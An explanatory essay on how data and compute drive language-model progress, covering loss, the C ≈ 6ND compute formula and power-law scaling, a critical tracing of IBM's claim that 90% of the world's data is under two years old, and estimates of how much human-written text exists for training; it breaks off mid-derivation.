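# How data and compute drive the progress of neural networks, and how much of the world's data is recent

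## Data, compute and loss: the background

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and training is the process that sets them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, and so are most systems that recognize images, transcribe speech or translate. Training requires data (the examples the network learns from) and compute (the arithmetic a computer performs while the network learns). Over the past decade, developers have supplied far more of both, and the networks have become far more capable.

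One popular explanation attributes the progress of neural networks mainly to the rapid growth of the world's data. According to an often-repeated figure, 90% of that data is less than two years old. Whether the explanation holds depends on how much data and compute go into a training run, and how they affect the resulting loss.

### Tokens, parameters and pretraining

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which are neural networks that process and produce text. Before a model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI paper that shaped much of this subject, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words from web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or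 0.71 words per token. Their tokenizer had a fixed list of 50,257 possible tokens. The amount of training data, D, is the number of tokens a model trains on.

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, and N is the number of them. The network uses nearly all of them in the same way, multiplying an incoming number by the parameter and adding the product to a sum. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has about 175 billion parameters.

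Pretraining is the first stage of training, and *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how it works. The parameters start at random values. At each position in a stretch of text, the model uses only the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already supplies the correct next token. Later stages of training turn the resulting predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and works through problems.

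### How to score a prediction

The standard score is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Lower is better, and zero would mean that the model had given every correct token a probability of 100%.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model "I" and look up the probability of "really", then give it "I really" and look up the probability of "like", and do the same for "chocolate". Here are some invented probabilities for three tokens, from an early version of a model and a later one.

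| Text so far | Next token | Early model: probability | Early model: −ln | Later model: probability | Later model: −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| Average (the loss) | | | 2.30 | | 1.61 |

The early model's loss is (2.30 + 0.69 + 3.91) / 3 = 2.30. This is the natural logarithm of 10, so the model was on average as uncertain as if there were ten equally likely tokens. The later model's loss of 1.61 is the logarithm of 5, equivalent to five equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over a list of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

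Small differences in loss have a large effect on the probability of a long text, because they add up across tokens. Lowering the loss by 0.01 makes a 1,000-token page about 22,000 times more probable.

Loss also has a second meaning, which matters later in the argument. With logarithms to base 2 instead of natural ones, the loss comes out in bits, and it equals the number of bits per token that a file compressor built on the model would need to store the text. Greene tried this with Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a megabyte of news articles that appeared after the models did. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The ordinary compression program gzip got the articles down to 3.03. The Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters got them to 0.80, the one with 4 billion to 0.66 and the one with 14 billion to 0.60. (The comparison leaves out the size of the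 models themselves, and the smallest takes up 600 megabytes, so nobody should throw gzip away.)

A model can do well on its own training text by memorizing it, so developers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this. More recently, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on the same held-out code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes these losses for the AI evaluation group METR. Using the same text matters because some text is easier to predict, and a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each prediction harder. If one model has a loss of 2.3 on one test and another has a loss of 2.1 on a different test, the second model may not be better.

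### The cost of a training run

Training compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. For most language models a very short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. Learning from the prediction takes another four. The training program works backward from the output, layer by layer, and does two calculations at each layer. It calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed, which determines how to adjust the parameter. It also calculates how the loss would change if the layer's inputs changed, which is used in the calculations for the layer before it. Each of these takes about as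 many operations as the prediction, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2.

*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, derives this count for a single layer. It agrees with a tally by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, which found that in a small network the backward calculation took twice as many operations as the forward one in every layer except the first. The two were equal in the first layer because there is no earlier layer to pass gradients back to.

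GPT-3 makes a good worked example because Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published all the numbers. It has 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

A machine that performed a million billion operations every second would need ten years to train GPT-3. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model from a group of Swiss universities, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twenty times GPT-3's figure, for a model less than half the size. The increase comes entirely from training on fifty times as much data. Developers with a fixed amount of compute can trade model size against data, and how they should do so is a research question of its own.

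The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, because that part depends on the length of the text and not on the number of parameters. Brown and colleagues say the omitted part was usually under 10% of the total computation for the models of their day, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts it at about 2% for a recent model.

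Using the wrong N causes a larger error. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active at a time. *UberWeb* (2026), which lists estimates for several open models, therefore uses 13 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens to get 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give an estimate about thirty times too high.

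D counts tokens processed, so it can be larger than the amount of distinct text a developer owns. If a developer makes two passes through the same text, every token counts twice. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) explicitly counts tokens this way.

C measures the arithmetic that training requires, which is much less than the hardware could have done in the same time. During steady pretraining, the Beam model's chips did useful arithmetic at 21% of their theoretical peak.

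### Power laws and exponential growth

Two kinds of curve come up constantly in discussions of AI and data, and people often mix them up.

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For loss and data it has the form

L = a / Dᵇ

where a is a constant and b is the exponent. Multiply the data by some factor and the loss always shrinks by the same proportion, no matter how much data there was to begin with. Take b = 0.1, a round number for illustration. Doubling the data then cuts the loss by 7%, and ten times the data cuts it by 21%. To halve the loss takes 2¹⁰ times the data, or 1,024 times.

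Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − b × log D

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. On logarithmic axes, where the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100, a power law is therefore a straight line, and researchers who see one are tempted to take out a ruler and extend it. Kaplan and colleagues found such lines for parameters, data and compute; in their fit, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Fitted formulas of this sort are called scaling laws. The line cannot go on down forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Many scaling laws therefore add a constant, the irreducible loss, and the straight line appears only after subtracting it.

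Exponential growth is growth by a fixed percentage in each period of time. The natural way to measure it is by its doubling time. For example, something that grows by 41% a year doubles about every two years. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear time axis.

Loss is a power law in data, while the world's data grows exponentially in time. If loss fell exponentially with data, every additional billion tokens would cut it by the same percentage. Under the power law above, going from 1 billion to 2 billion tokens cuts the loss by 7%, while going from 1,000 billion to 1,001 billion cuts it by about 0.01%. The exponential growth of data works against these diminishing returns. Suppose that training data doubles every two years, that the loss starts at 4.00, and that the exponent is still 0.1:

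| Years | Training data | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2× | 3.73 |
| 4 | 4× | 3.48 |
| 10 | 32× | 2.83 |
| 20 | 1,024× | 2.00 |

The amount of data grows very rapidly, while the loss falls by a steady 3.4% a year. The usefulness of that decline depends on what a model with a loss of 2 can do that a model with a loss of 4 cannot, and this can't be calculated from the formula.

### The argument from data to AI progress

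With these terms in place, the popular explanation becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. The world's data grows so fast that most of it is recent.
2. Developers can use this data to train neural networks.
3. Neural networks improve predictably with more data and compute.
4. A better predictor is a more capable system.

Therefore, the growth of data drives the progress of AI.

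The first premise rests on exponential growth. If the stock of data doubles every two years, half of all data is always less than two years old, and a shorter doubling time makes the recent share larger.

The second premise connects the world's data to D. Pretraining needs no labels, so in principle any text can be used, and similar methods work on images, sound and video. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in their opening lines that "the world's text provides a wealth of data" for this kind of learning.

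"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also contains the classic statement of the third premise, that language models improve "smoothly and predictably" as developers scale up model size, data and compute together. The premise includes compute because data is of no use without it. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, doubling the tokens doubles the arithmetic, even if the model stays the same size.

The fourth premise connects lower loss to greater ability. To give a high probability to "408" after "17 × 24 =", a model must either do something equivalent to multiplication or have memorized the answer, and no model can memorize every product. Much the same is true of predicting the next line of a proof or a computer program. Brown and colleagues observed in 2020 that loss "correlates well with many downstream tasks", which was part of their case for building GPT-3. In the strongest recent statement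 of this view, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

The argument has three premises: more data in the world means more tokens for training, more tokens mean a lower loss, and a lower loss means a system that can do more. If all three hold, the growth rate of the world's data is a guide to how fast AI will improve.

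## The claim that most of the world's data was created in the last two years

People usually cite two numbers for the first premise of the argument: people create 2.5 quintillion bytes of data a day, and 90% of the world's data is less than two years old. A quintillion is 10¹⁸, so one day's data would fill 2.5 million one-terabyte disks. Both numbers come from IBM, which seems never to have explained how it got them.

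### Where the 90% comes from

The oldest version found so far is in a newspaper advertisement, IBM's *Smarter Computing* (2011). The agency Ogilvy & Mather prepared it that April for the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, to promote computing "designed for big data". IBM wrote that the world was creating 2.5 quintillion bytes a day, "so much that 90% of the data in the world today" dated from the previous two years. IBM named no study as the source of the 90% figure, though it did for other statistics in the advertisement, such as how often business leaders make decisions without the information they need.

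The sentence reappeared that October in a press release, StorageNewsletter's *Every Day We Create 2.5 Quintillion Bytes of Data* (2011), about IBM's interviews with 1,734 chief marketing officers. Interviews with marketing officers can't establish how much data the world holds, and the press release gives no other source for the figure. An IBM sales brochure lists some of the data IBM had in mind (climate sensors, social media posts, pictures and videos, purchase records, phone GPS signals) but doesn't add up the amounts.

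The daily rate looks reasonable for its time. It comes to 0.91 zettabytes a year (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). The market research firm IDC had estimated that the world created and copied 0.8 zettabytes in 2009 and would reach 1.2 in 2010, according to EMC's *Study Projects Nearly 45 Fold Annual Data Growth by 2020* (2010). EMC sold storage equipment and sponsored the research. IBM's rate falls between IDC's two figures, so it may be based on them, though this is a guess. The 90% is harder to explain this way. IDC's headline finding in 2011 was that the world's data was more than doubling every two years, which would make a little over half of it less than two years old (EMC, *World's Data More Than Doubling Every Two Years*, 2011).

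After 2011, the claim spread mostly by copying. *Big data*, a blog post on Microsoft's site, took it from Wikipedia. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF included the 90% figure in a May 2013 press release. International Business Times reported that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, told a retail trade show the figure was 80%. Labmate Online's *How Much Data Does the World Generate?* (2017) credited both numbers to another company, Domo, a software firm that publishes an annual infographic about internet use.

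The best-known version of the claim is probably in the *Forbes* article *How Much Data Do We Create Every Day?* (Marr, 2018). Marr wrote that the world created 2.5 quintillion bytes a day "at our current pace", the same number IBM had used seven years earlier. The US Supreme Court has a copy of the article in its file of cited web pages. The copy dates from 2022 or later, because it carries a *Forbes* notice that the article is more than four years old.

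Another version of the claim replaces two years with "12 months". In 2016 the biostatistician Thomas Lumley tried to find its origin in *Tracing a data factoid*. A tweet linked to a *Huffington Post* story, which credited a firm called Constellation Research but gave no details. Most other appearances of the claim had no source, or credited that story's writer or the same firm. Lumley then found a 2015 presentation by the software company Oracle that cited Constellation Research for the two-year version. He guessed that the 12-month version was IBM's old estimate with the period changed, rather than a new estimate.

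In 2019 an IBM executive told TechRadar, in *Why IBM wants to be the brains behind the world's data*, that people generate 2.5 quintillion bytes a day, but that this is "a fraction of one percent" of all the data being created. In 2011 the same figure had referred to the world's entire daily output.

### What counts as creating data

The claim is unclear partly because "created" can mean that a device captured, copied, transmitted or stored the data, or that somebody still has it. The amount of data differs enormously between these meanings.

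For scientific instruments, "created" in its broadest sense means captured. During the search for the Higgs boson, the sensors at CERN's particle accelerator sent out about 1,000 gigabytes a second, according to *One in a Million* (Lesk, 2012). At that rate, they would send out 30 exabytes in a year (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes). The instruments discarded nearly all of the data immediately, and the physicists saved one part in 15,000.

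Copying inflates the count most for entertainment. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (Hilbert and López, 2012) gives two counts for television. The world's stations made about 69 petabytes of original programming in 2002 (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). The world's 1.6 billion television sets displayed 1,113,000 petabytes in 2000, about 16,000 times as much, because millions of sets were showing the same programs. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, by IDC's chief executive (Larini, 2026), puts original content at one tenth of the data that the world generates, so copies still make up most of it.

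Data can also be transmitted without being stored. Researchers at UC Berkeley estimated in *How Much Information? 2003* that the telephone calls of 2002 would have taken up 17.3 exabytes if stored digitally. All the new information stored that year, on paper, film, disks and tape, came to about 5 exabytes.

IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* estimates that the world created or copied 64.2 zettabytes of data in 2020, and that less than 2% of it survived into 2021. The rest included streamed video, which exists only while somebody watches it, and temporary files that newer data soon overwrote. The total for new data in 2020 is therefore either 64.2 zettabytes or less than 1.3, depending on whether it includes data that didn't survive into 2021.

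IDC's series, which journalists and companies quote most, uses the broad definition. In its forecast summary, the firm describes the series as a measure of data "created, captured, replicated, and consumed each year" (IDC, 2025). As Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* pointed out, the count does not separate these stages. If someone films a concert and uploads the video, and a thousand people watch it, the same footage can be counted many times.

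Bytes are also a poor measure of content. Lesk gives the example of a photographer who replaces a 1-megapixel camera with a 10-megapixel one. The new pictures can easily take up ten times the space without being ten times as valuable. If the photographer took 1,000 pictures with each camera, half of the pictures would be old, but about 91% of the collection would be recent when measured in bytes, as IBM measures data.

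### Stock and flow

IBM's sentence also combines a stock with a flow. A stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, like the water in a reservoir, and a flow is the amount that arrives over a period, like the water a river brings in each day. "The data in the world today" is a stock, and 2.5 quintillion bytes a day is a flow. The two are easy to confuse. ITPro's *IBM IOD 2011* reported IBM's announcement with "amassed" in place of "created", which would be right only if nobody had deleted anything. IDC's older name for its yearly total, the "digital universe", makes the confusion worse because it sounds like everything in existence.

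If nobody deletes anything, the recent share follows from the growth rate alone. Call the stock today S, and suppose that it grows by a fraction g every year. Then k years ago it was

S / (1 + g)ᵏ

Everything beyond that amount has appeared since, so the share of the stock that is less than k years old is

recent share = [S − S / (1 + g)ᵏ] / S = 1 − (1 + g)⁻ᵏ

If the amount of data grows by 23% a year, the share created in the last two years is 1 − 1/1.23² = 0.34, or about a third. About 90% was created in the last eleven years.

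If 90% of the world's data was created in the last two years, as IBM claimed, the total must have grown tenfold in that time. Then (1 + g)² = 10, so the world's data would have to grow to about 3.16 times its size every year, doubling about every seven months.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Share less than two years old |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 3.3 years | 34% |
| 41% | 2 years | 50% |
| 62% | 1.4 years | 62% |
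| 100% | 1 year | 75% |
| 216% | 7 months | 90% |
| 900% | 3.6 months | 99% |

Most studies estimate the flow rather than the stock. The formula also works for them if the flow has been growing at the same rate for a long time. Suppose this year's flow is F and the annual growth rate is g. Last year's flow was F/(1 + g), the year before's was F/(1 + g)², and so on. These add up to a stock of F(1 + g)/g, which is a fixed multiple of F, so the stock grows at the same rate as the flow.

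In this formula, the share of data that is recent depends on the growth rate, not the date. If data grows steadily at 216% a year, 90% of it is less than two years old in 1990, in 2011 and in 2026. The 90% figure therefore can't show that anything special has happened lately, though people in any of those years could take it as a sign of an unprecedented flood of data.

This partly excuses the writers who kept repeating the 90%. Lumley allowed that it might still be true in 2016 if growth had continued. But the percentage can stay constant only if the amount of data created each day grows, and the writers kept quoting the same 2.5 quintillion bytes a day. Had the 90% held from 2011 to 2018, the daily amount would have grown more than 3,000-fold, so Marr's 90% and his 2.5 quintillion bytes a day cannot both be right. If the daily amount had stayed the same, the share would have been much lower.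 By IBM's numbers, the world held at most about 2 zettabytes in 2011. Seven more years at 0.91 zettabytes a year would have brought the total to 8.4 zettabytes, with 1.8 of that, or 22%, from the last two years. Even if there had been no data at all in 2011, the share would be only 29%.

### What deletion does to the share

People do delete data, and deletion can push the recent share up. Suppose that a fraction d of the existing stock disappears every year, while new data more than makes up for it and the stock still grows by g. Of the data that existed k years ago, only (1 − d)ᵏ is left, so

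recent share = 1 − [(1 − d) / (1 + g)]ᵏ

If a stock of data grows by 25% a year and nothing is deleted, 36% of it is less than two years old. If a fifth of the stock is deleted each year and it still grows by 25% overall, the share is 59%. If half is deleted each year, the share is 84%, and it reaches 90% when about 60% is deleted each year.

Stored data can be mostly recent even if the total amount isn't growing. A security camera that records over its own footage every 30 days never holds anything more than a month old.

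The effect of deletion on the recent share depends on which data people delete. The formula assumes that old and new data are equally likely to be deleted, which fits a company that clears out its archives but not the 98% of data that is lost within a year or so. If people quickly delete 98% of all new data and keep the other 2% for good, the stock of surviving data grows at the same rate as the flow of new data, and its recent share is the same as if nobody had deleted anything. Quick deletion raises the recent share only if the count covers everything on every device at one moment, including temporary files that last an hour. Most of the data in such a count could well be recent, though most of it would be gone by the next count.

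### The measured series

Several groups have tried to measure the world's data, and their growth rates can go straight into the formula.

Lesk's 1997 paper *How Much Information Is There In the World?* estimated the amount of information in each medium. Photographs came to 520 petabytes a year, distinct television programs to 80, and American telephone calls to 4,000. Lesk concluded that the total was thousands of petabytes, and called 12,000, a figure from a letter that had prompted the paper, "perhaps not an unreasonable guess". Most of the estimates were of data produced per year, so their sum doesn't measure how much data existed at one time, and Lesk gave no growth rate for it.

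Lesk wrote that the Web had been growing tenfold each year. At that rate, 99% of the Web was less than two years old, so a stronger claim than IBM's was true of this one new medium in the mid-1990s. The Web couldn't keep growing that fast. Lesk thought that the number of users might increase by a factor of twenty, and the text per user by another factor of twenty. Together, these increases would make the Web 400 times larger, a size it would reach in less than three years if it kept growing tenfold each year.

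*How Much Information?*, a 2000 Berkeley study by Lyman and Varian, aimed to estimate yearly production and accumulated stock separately, counting original information but not copies. Their group estimated that 1 to 2 exabytes of new information were produced in 1999, and later revised this to 2 to 3 exabytes. The repeat study found 5 exabytes for 2002 and estimated growth at about 30% a year. At that rate, 41% of all information produced to date would come from the last two years.

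That 30% figure is doubtful. The study's upper estimates rise by 69% over the three years between the two surveys, which is only 19% a year. The 2002 total also includes 1.3 exabytes on MiniDV tapes, minidiscs and flash memory, which the first survey had left out. Without them, the three-year increase is 28%, though this understates the growth because some people had switched from older tapes to the new ones. A share of 41% is therefore on the high side.

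*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) is the most careful measurement of a stock of data. Hilbert and López used more than 1,100 sources to track 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007, including paper, vinyl records, X-ray film and disks. They corrected for compression, so that putting the same information in a smaller file would not count as a loss. They included copies, and they measured capacity rather than the data stored because nobody knew how full the world's hard disks were. Storage capacity grew by 23% a year, reaching 290 exabytes in 2007. Their 2012 paper revised these figures slightly, to 25% a year and 309 exabytes, up from 2.6 in 1986. At these growth rates, 34% to 36% of the data stored in 2007 was less than two years old, if the disks stayed about equally full and nobody deleted anything.

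IDC's flows grew faster, especially around the time of IBM's advertisement:

| Year | Zettabytes created and copied |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.8 |
| 2010 | 1.2 |
| 2011 | 1.8 |
| 2012 | 2.8 |
| 2018 | 33 |
| 2020 | 64.2 |
| 2025 | 218 |
| 2029 (forecast) | 539 |

The 2012 figure is from EMC's *New Digital Universe Study Reveals Big Data Gap* (2012), and the 2018 figure is from a later IDC white paper. The last two figures are converted from Larini's rates of 6.9 petabytes a second in 2025 and 17.1 in 2029. IDC has revised its method over the years, so the figures in the table were not all measured the same way. IDC's forecasts have also tended to be too low. In 2012 it forecast 40 zettabytes for 2020, and in 2018 it forecast 175 for 2025.

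These numbers can be used to test IBM's claim for the year it appeared. IDC's flows for 2009 and 2010 add up to 2.0 zettabytes. If they were 90% of all data, everything from before 2009 would come to only 0.22 zettabytes. But IDC reported that the flow grew by 62% in 2009, which puts 2008 alone at 0.49 zettabytes. Including 2008 lowers the recent share to 80%. Extending the 62% growth back through all earlier years lowers it to 61%, and if growth was slower before 2009, the share was lower still. So even at the height of its growth, IDC's series, which includes copies and phone calls, puts the recent share well below 90%.

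Data growth didn't reach the rate implied by IBM's claim in later years either. The yearly flow of data grew 36-fold from 2011 to 2020, but at IBM's implied rate it would have grown about 32,000-fold.

This is what the measured and forecast growth rates imply, assuming steady growth and no deletion:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Yearly growth | Share less than two years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
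| Lesk | The Web | mid-1990s | 900% | 99% |
| *How Much Information? 2003* | New original information stored | 1999–2002 | 30% | 41% |
| Hilbert and López | Storage capacity | 1986–2007 | 23–25% | 34–36% |
| EMC | Data created and copied | 2009 | 62% | 62% |
| IDC | Data created and copied | 2020–2025 (forecast) | 23% | 34% |
| IDC | Storage capacity | 2020–2025 (forecast) | 19% | 30% |
| IDC and Larini | Data created and copied | 2020–2025 (later estimate) | 28% | 39% |
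| Larini | Data generated | 2025–2029 (forecast) | 25% | 36% |

Storage capacity has lately grown more slowly than data creation, which reverses the earlier trend. Hilbert and López estimate that all the world's devices and paper could have held less than 1% of what people communicated in 1986, and 16% of what they communicated in 2007. In 2021, IDC forecast that storage capacity would grow by 19% a year and data creation by 23%. According to the summary of IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025-2029*, data generation is still accelerating while storage expands with "uncertainty and restraint". The data that people keep is therefore probably growing more slowly than the headline numbers for data creation.

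It is hard to check from outside how much new data is kept. By IDC's figures, less than 1.3 zettabytes of the data created in 2020 was kept, and the world's devices could hold 6.7 zettabytes. The new data therefore took up less than a fifth of the capacity. Its share of the data actually stored was larger, since disks are never completely full, but calculating that share requires knowing how full they were. IDC estimates this in a report that costs $7,500.

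### How to get 99.8%

Taking the old data from one study and the new data from another can produce almost any recent share. Tech Expectations' *99.8 percent of the world's data* is a blog post by someone who could not find a source for the 90% claim and tried to work out the share instead. The post uses Lesk's 12 exabytes as all the information in the world in 1997, and IDC's totals for 2012 and 2013, 2.8 and 4.4 zettabytes, as the data from the last two years. Those two years add up to 7,200 exabytes, against 12 for the old data, so the recent share comes out as 99.8%.

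The blogger ends the post by saying that this needs more investigation. The most obvious problem is that the calculation leaves everything created from 1998 to 2011 out of the old data. Adding just three of those years, with IDC's own figures of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8 zettabytes for 2009 to 2011, lowers the share created in the last two years from 99.8% to 65%.

The definitions also differ. The 12 exabytes was the guess in the letter to Lesk, who had tried to allow for duplicates in television and recorded music. IDC counts every copy. Some of the apparent growth between 1997 and 2012 therefore comes from counting a television program every time it reaches a screen instead of once.

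The method that gives 99.8% can also give an impossible share. IDC's flow for 2020 was 64.2 zettabytes, while all the world's storage devices could hold 6.7 zettabytes that year. Dividing the first figure by the second would mean that 958% of the world's data was created in the last twelve months.

### Where the claim could hold

None of these series supports the 90% claim for the world's data as a whole in any period. IDC's figures for data created and copied came closest around 2010, when perhaps 60% of the total to date was less than two years old. More recently, that share has been a little under 40%.

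IBM might have meant something narrower by "created". Lumley mentions a 2012 discussion on a website for skeptics, in which participants found the claim plausible on the assumption that the word meant stored on a permanent medium of the kind IBM sells. This reading is sensible, but the growth of storage doesn't support it. With capacity growing by 25% a year, 36% of stored data would be from the last two years if nothing were lost or erased. For that share to reach 90%, owners would have to lose or erase about 60% of everything they hold every year, which doesn't fit the assumption of permanent storage.

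The claim holds for some kinds of data. It was true of the Web in the mid-1990s, and it is true of any medium or service in its first two years. It is also true of security footage and other recordings that devices routinely overwrite, and may be true of a snapshot that includes all the world's temporary files. Outside these cases, a defensible version for the mid-2020s is that between a third and two fifths of the world's data is less than two years old, counting every copy and assuming that nobody deletes anything. Growth of 25% to 28% a year is still fast, but nine-tenths of the total is copies, and the amount of human-written text that could train a language model need not grow nearly as fast.

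## How much human-written text exists for training

Language models learn mainly from text, which makes up a tiny part of the world's data. Epoch AI produced the best-known estimate of how much text exists. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated the stock of public human-written text and how fast training sets were growing, then worked out when one training run would need the entire stock. Epoch AI revised the study in 2024, and people now mostly cite the revised figures.

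### Counting the text on the web

Nobody has a complete copy of the web, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated its size from Google's search index. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, and measured what share of pages in a large sample contained each word. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages.

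Estimates varied widely depending on the word used, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. They also depend on the choice of Google tool, because the programming interface used for these estimates reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page.

To convert pages into tokens, they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most open training sets draw on. Its average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, not counting the code that lays out the page. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so the calculation is

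(250 × 10⁹ pages) × (7,000 bytes per page) / (4 bytes per token) ≈ 440 × 10¹² tokens

When they ran the calculation many times, drawing each input from its range of uncertainty, the median came out at 510 trillion tokens.

Another way to estimate the amount of text is to start from the people who write it. Based on user statistics for the big online platforms, people uploaded an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling this by the number of internet users in each earlier year and adding up the years gives an estimate of 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes posts that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper bound on the indexed web.

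| Stock | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images (text equivalent) | 300 | – |
| Video (text equivalent) | 1,350 | – |

Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates that Common Crawl contains at least 100 trillion tokens. It doesn't give a more precise figure because so much of the archive is junk or duplicates.

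### The effective stock

For the same reason, Villalobos and colleagues reduced their total to allow for quality, relying on experiments by other groups. In one, researchers filtered Common Crawl down to 20% and then threw away half of the remainder. The models trained on the remaining tenth did best. Other researchers got good results with much milder filtering. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without making their models much worse.

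Villalobos and colleagues (2024) then raised their estimate of the stock of text, since a model can learn from several passes through the same text. Their summary of the revised study puts the increase at a factor of 2 to 5. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Values from the middle of these ranges give nearly the same answer. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and three passes through that make 300 trillion. So the 300 trillion includes only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

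The estimate has risen a great deal since 2022, when the same researchers put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it all by 2024. They had assumed that about half of a good training set had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repeated training on the same text raised it again.

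At 4 bytes a token, 300 trillion tokens take up 1.2 petabytes, which would fit on 1,200 one-terabyte disks. That is roughly one part in 50 million of the 64.2 zettabytes in IDC's count for 2020:

(1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes) / (64.2 × 10²¹ bytes) ≈ 1 / 53,000,000

At the 2020 rate, the world takes about 0.6 seconds to create and copy as many bytes as the effective stock holds. If nine-tenths of IDC's total is copies, the stock still equals only about one part in 5 million of the rest. The comparison makes text's share look larger than it is, because it compares several decades of text from the public web with a single year of other data.

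### How much of the text is recent

The growth rate of the web is harder to estimate than its size. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, even though people keep writing new pages. Villalobos and colleagues offer three possible explanations: old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, Google may be limiting the size of its index, or the methods for estimating its size may miss growth outside Western countries. The number of internet users was rising by 2% to 4% a year, and the number of tweets per user was roughly constant. Internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, but most traffic comes from people viewing content rather than writing it. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a growth rate of 0% to 10% a year for text.

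With growth of 5% a year and no deletion, the recent share is

1 − 1/1.05² = 0.093

If the amount of text grows 5% a year, about 9% of it is less than two years old and about 91% is older, nearly the reverse of IBM's claim. The recent share is 17% at 10% growth and zero if no text is being added. At 5% growth, 90% of the text would date from the last 47 years.

Deletion raises the share, but not to 90%. Studies of broken links find that between 2% and 16% of them stop working each year. Taking the highest rate of loss together with the highest rate of growth gives

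1 − (0.84 / 1.10)² = 0.42

This overstates the loss, because some pages only move to a new address and archives such as Common Crawl keep copies of others. The count based on internet users also suggests that a low share of the text is recent. If people uploaded about 300 trillion tokens in 2024, out of 3,100 trillion in total, about a tenth of the text came from that year and perhaps a fifth from the last two years.

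People may also be writing a smaller share of new text. One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation, according to Jassem's *Creeping AI* (September 2026). Some of the best sources of human writing are also shrinking. New questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell from over 200,000 a month to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Programmers now ask chatbots many of those questions, and the answers don't become public text.

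### When one training run would need all of it

Training sets have grown far faster than the text available for them. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The largest sets at the time had around 10 trillion tokens.

They also made a second projection from the growth of compute, since developers can't keep enlarging their training sets without more of it. This starts from C ≈ 6ND and assumes about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the compute-optimal ratio. Then N = D/20, so C = 6D²/20, and

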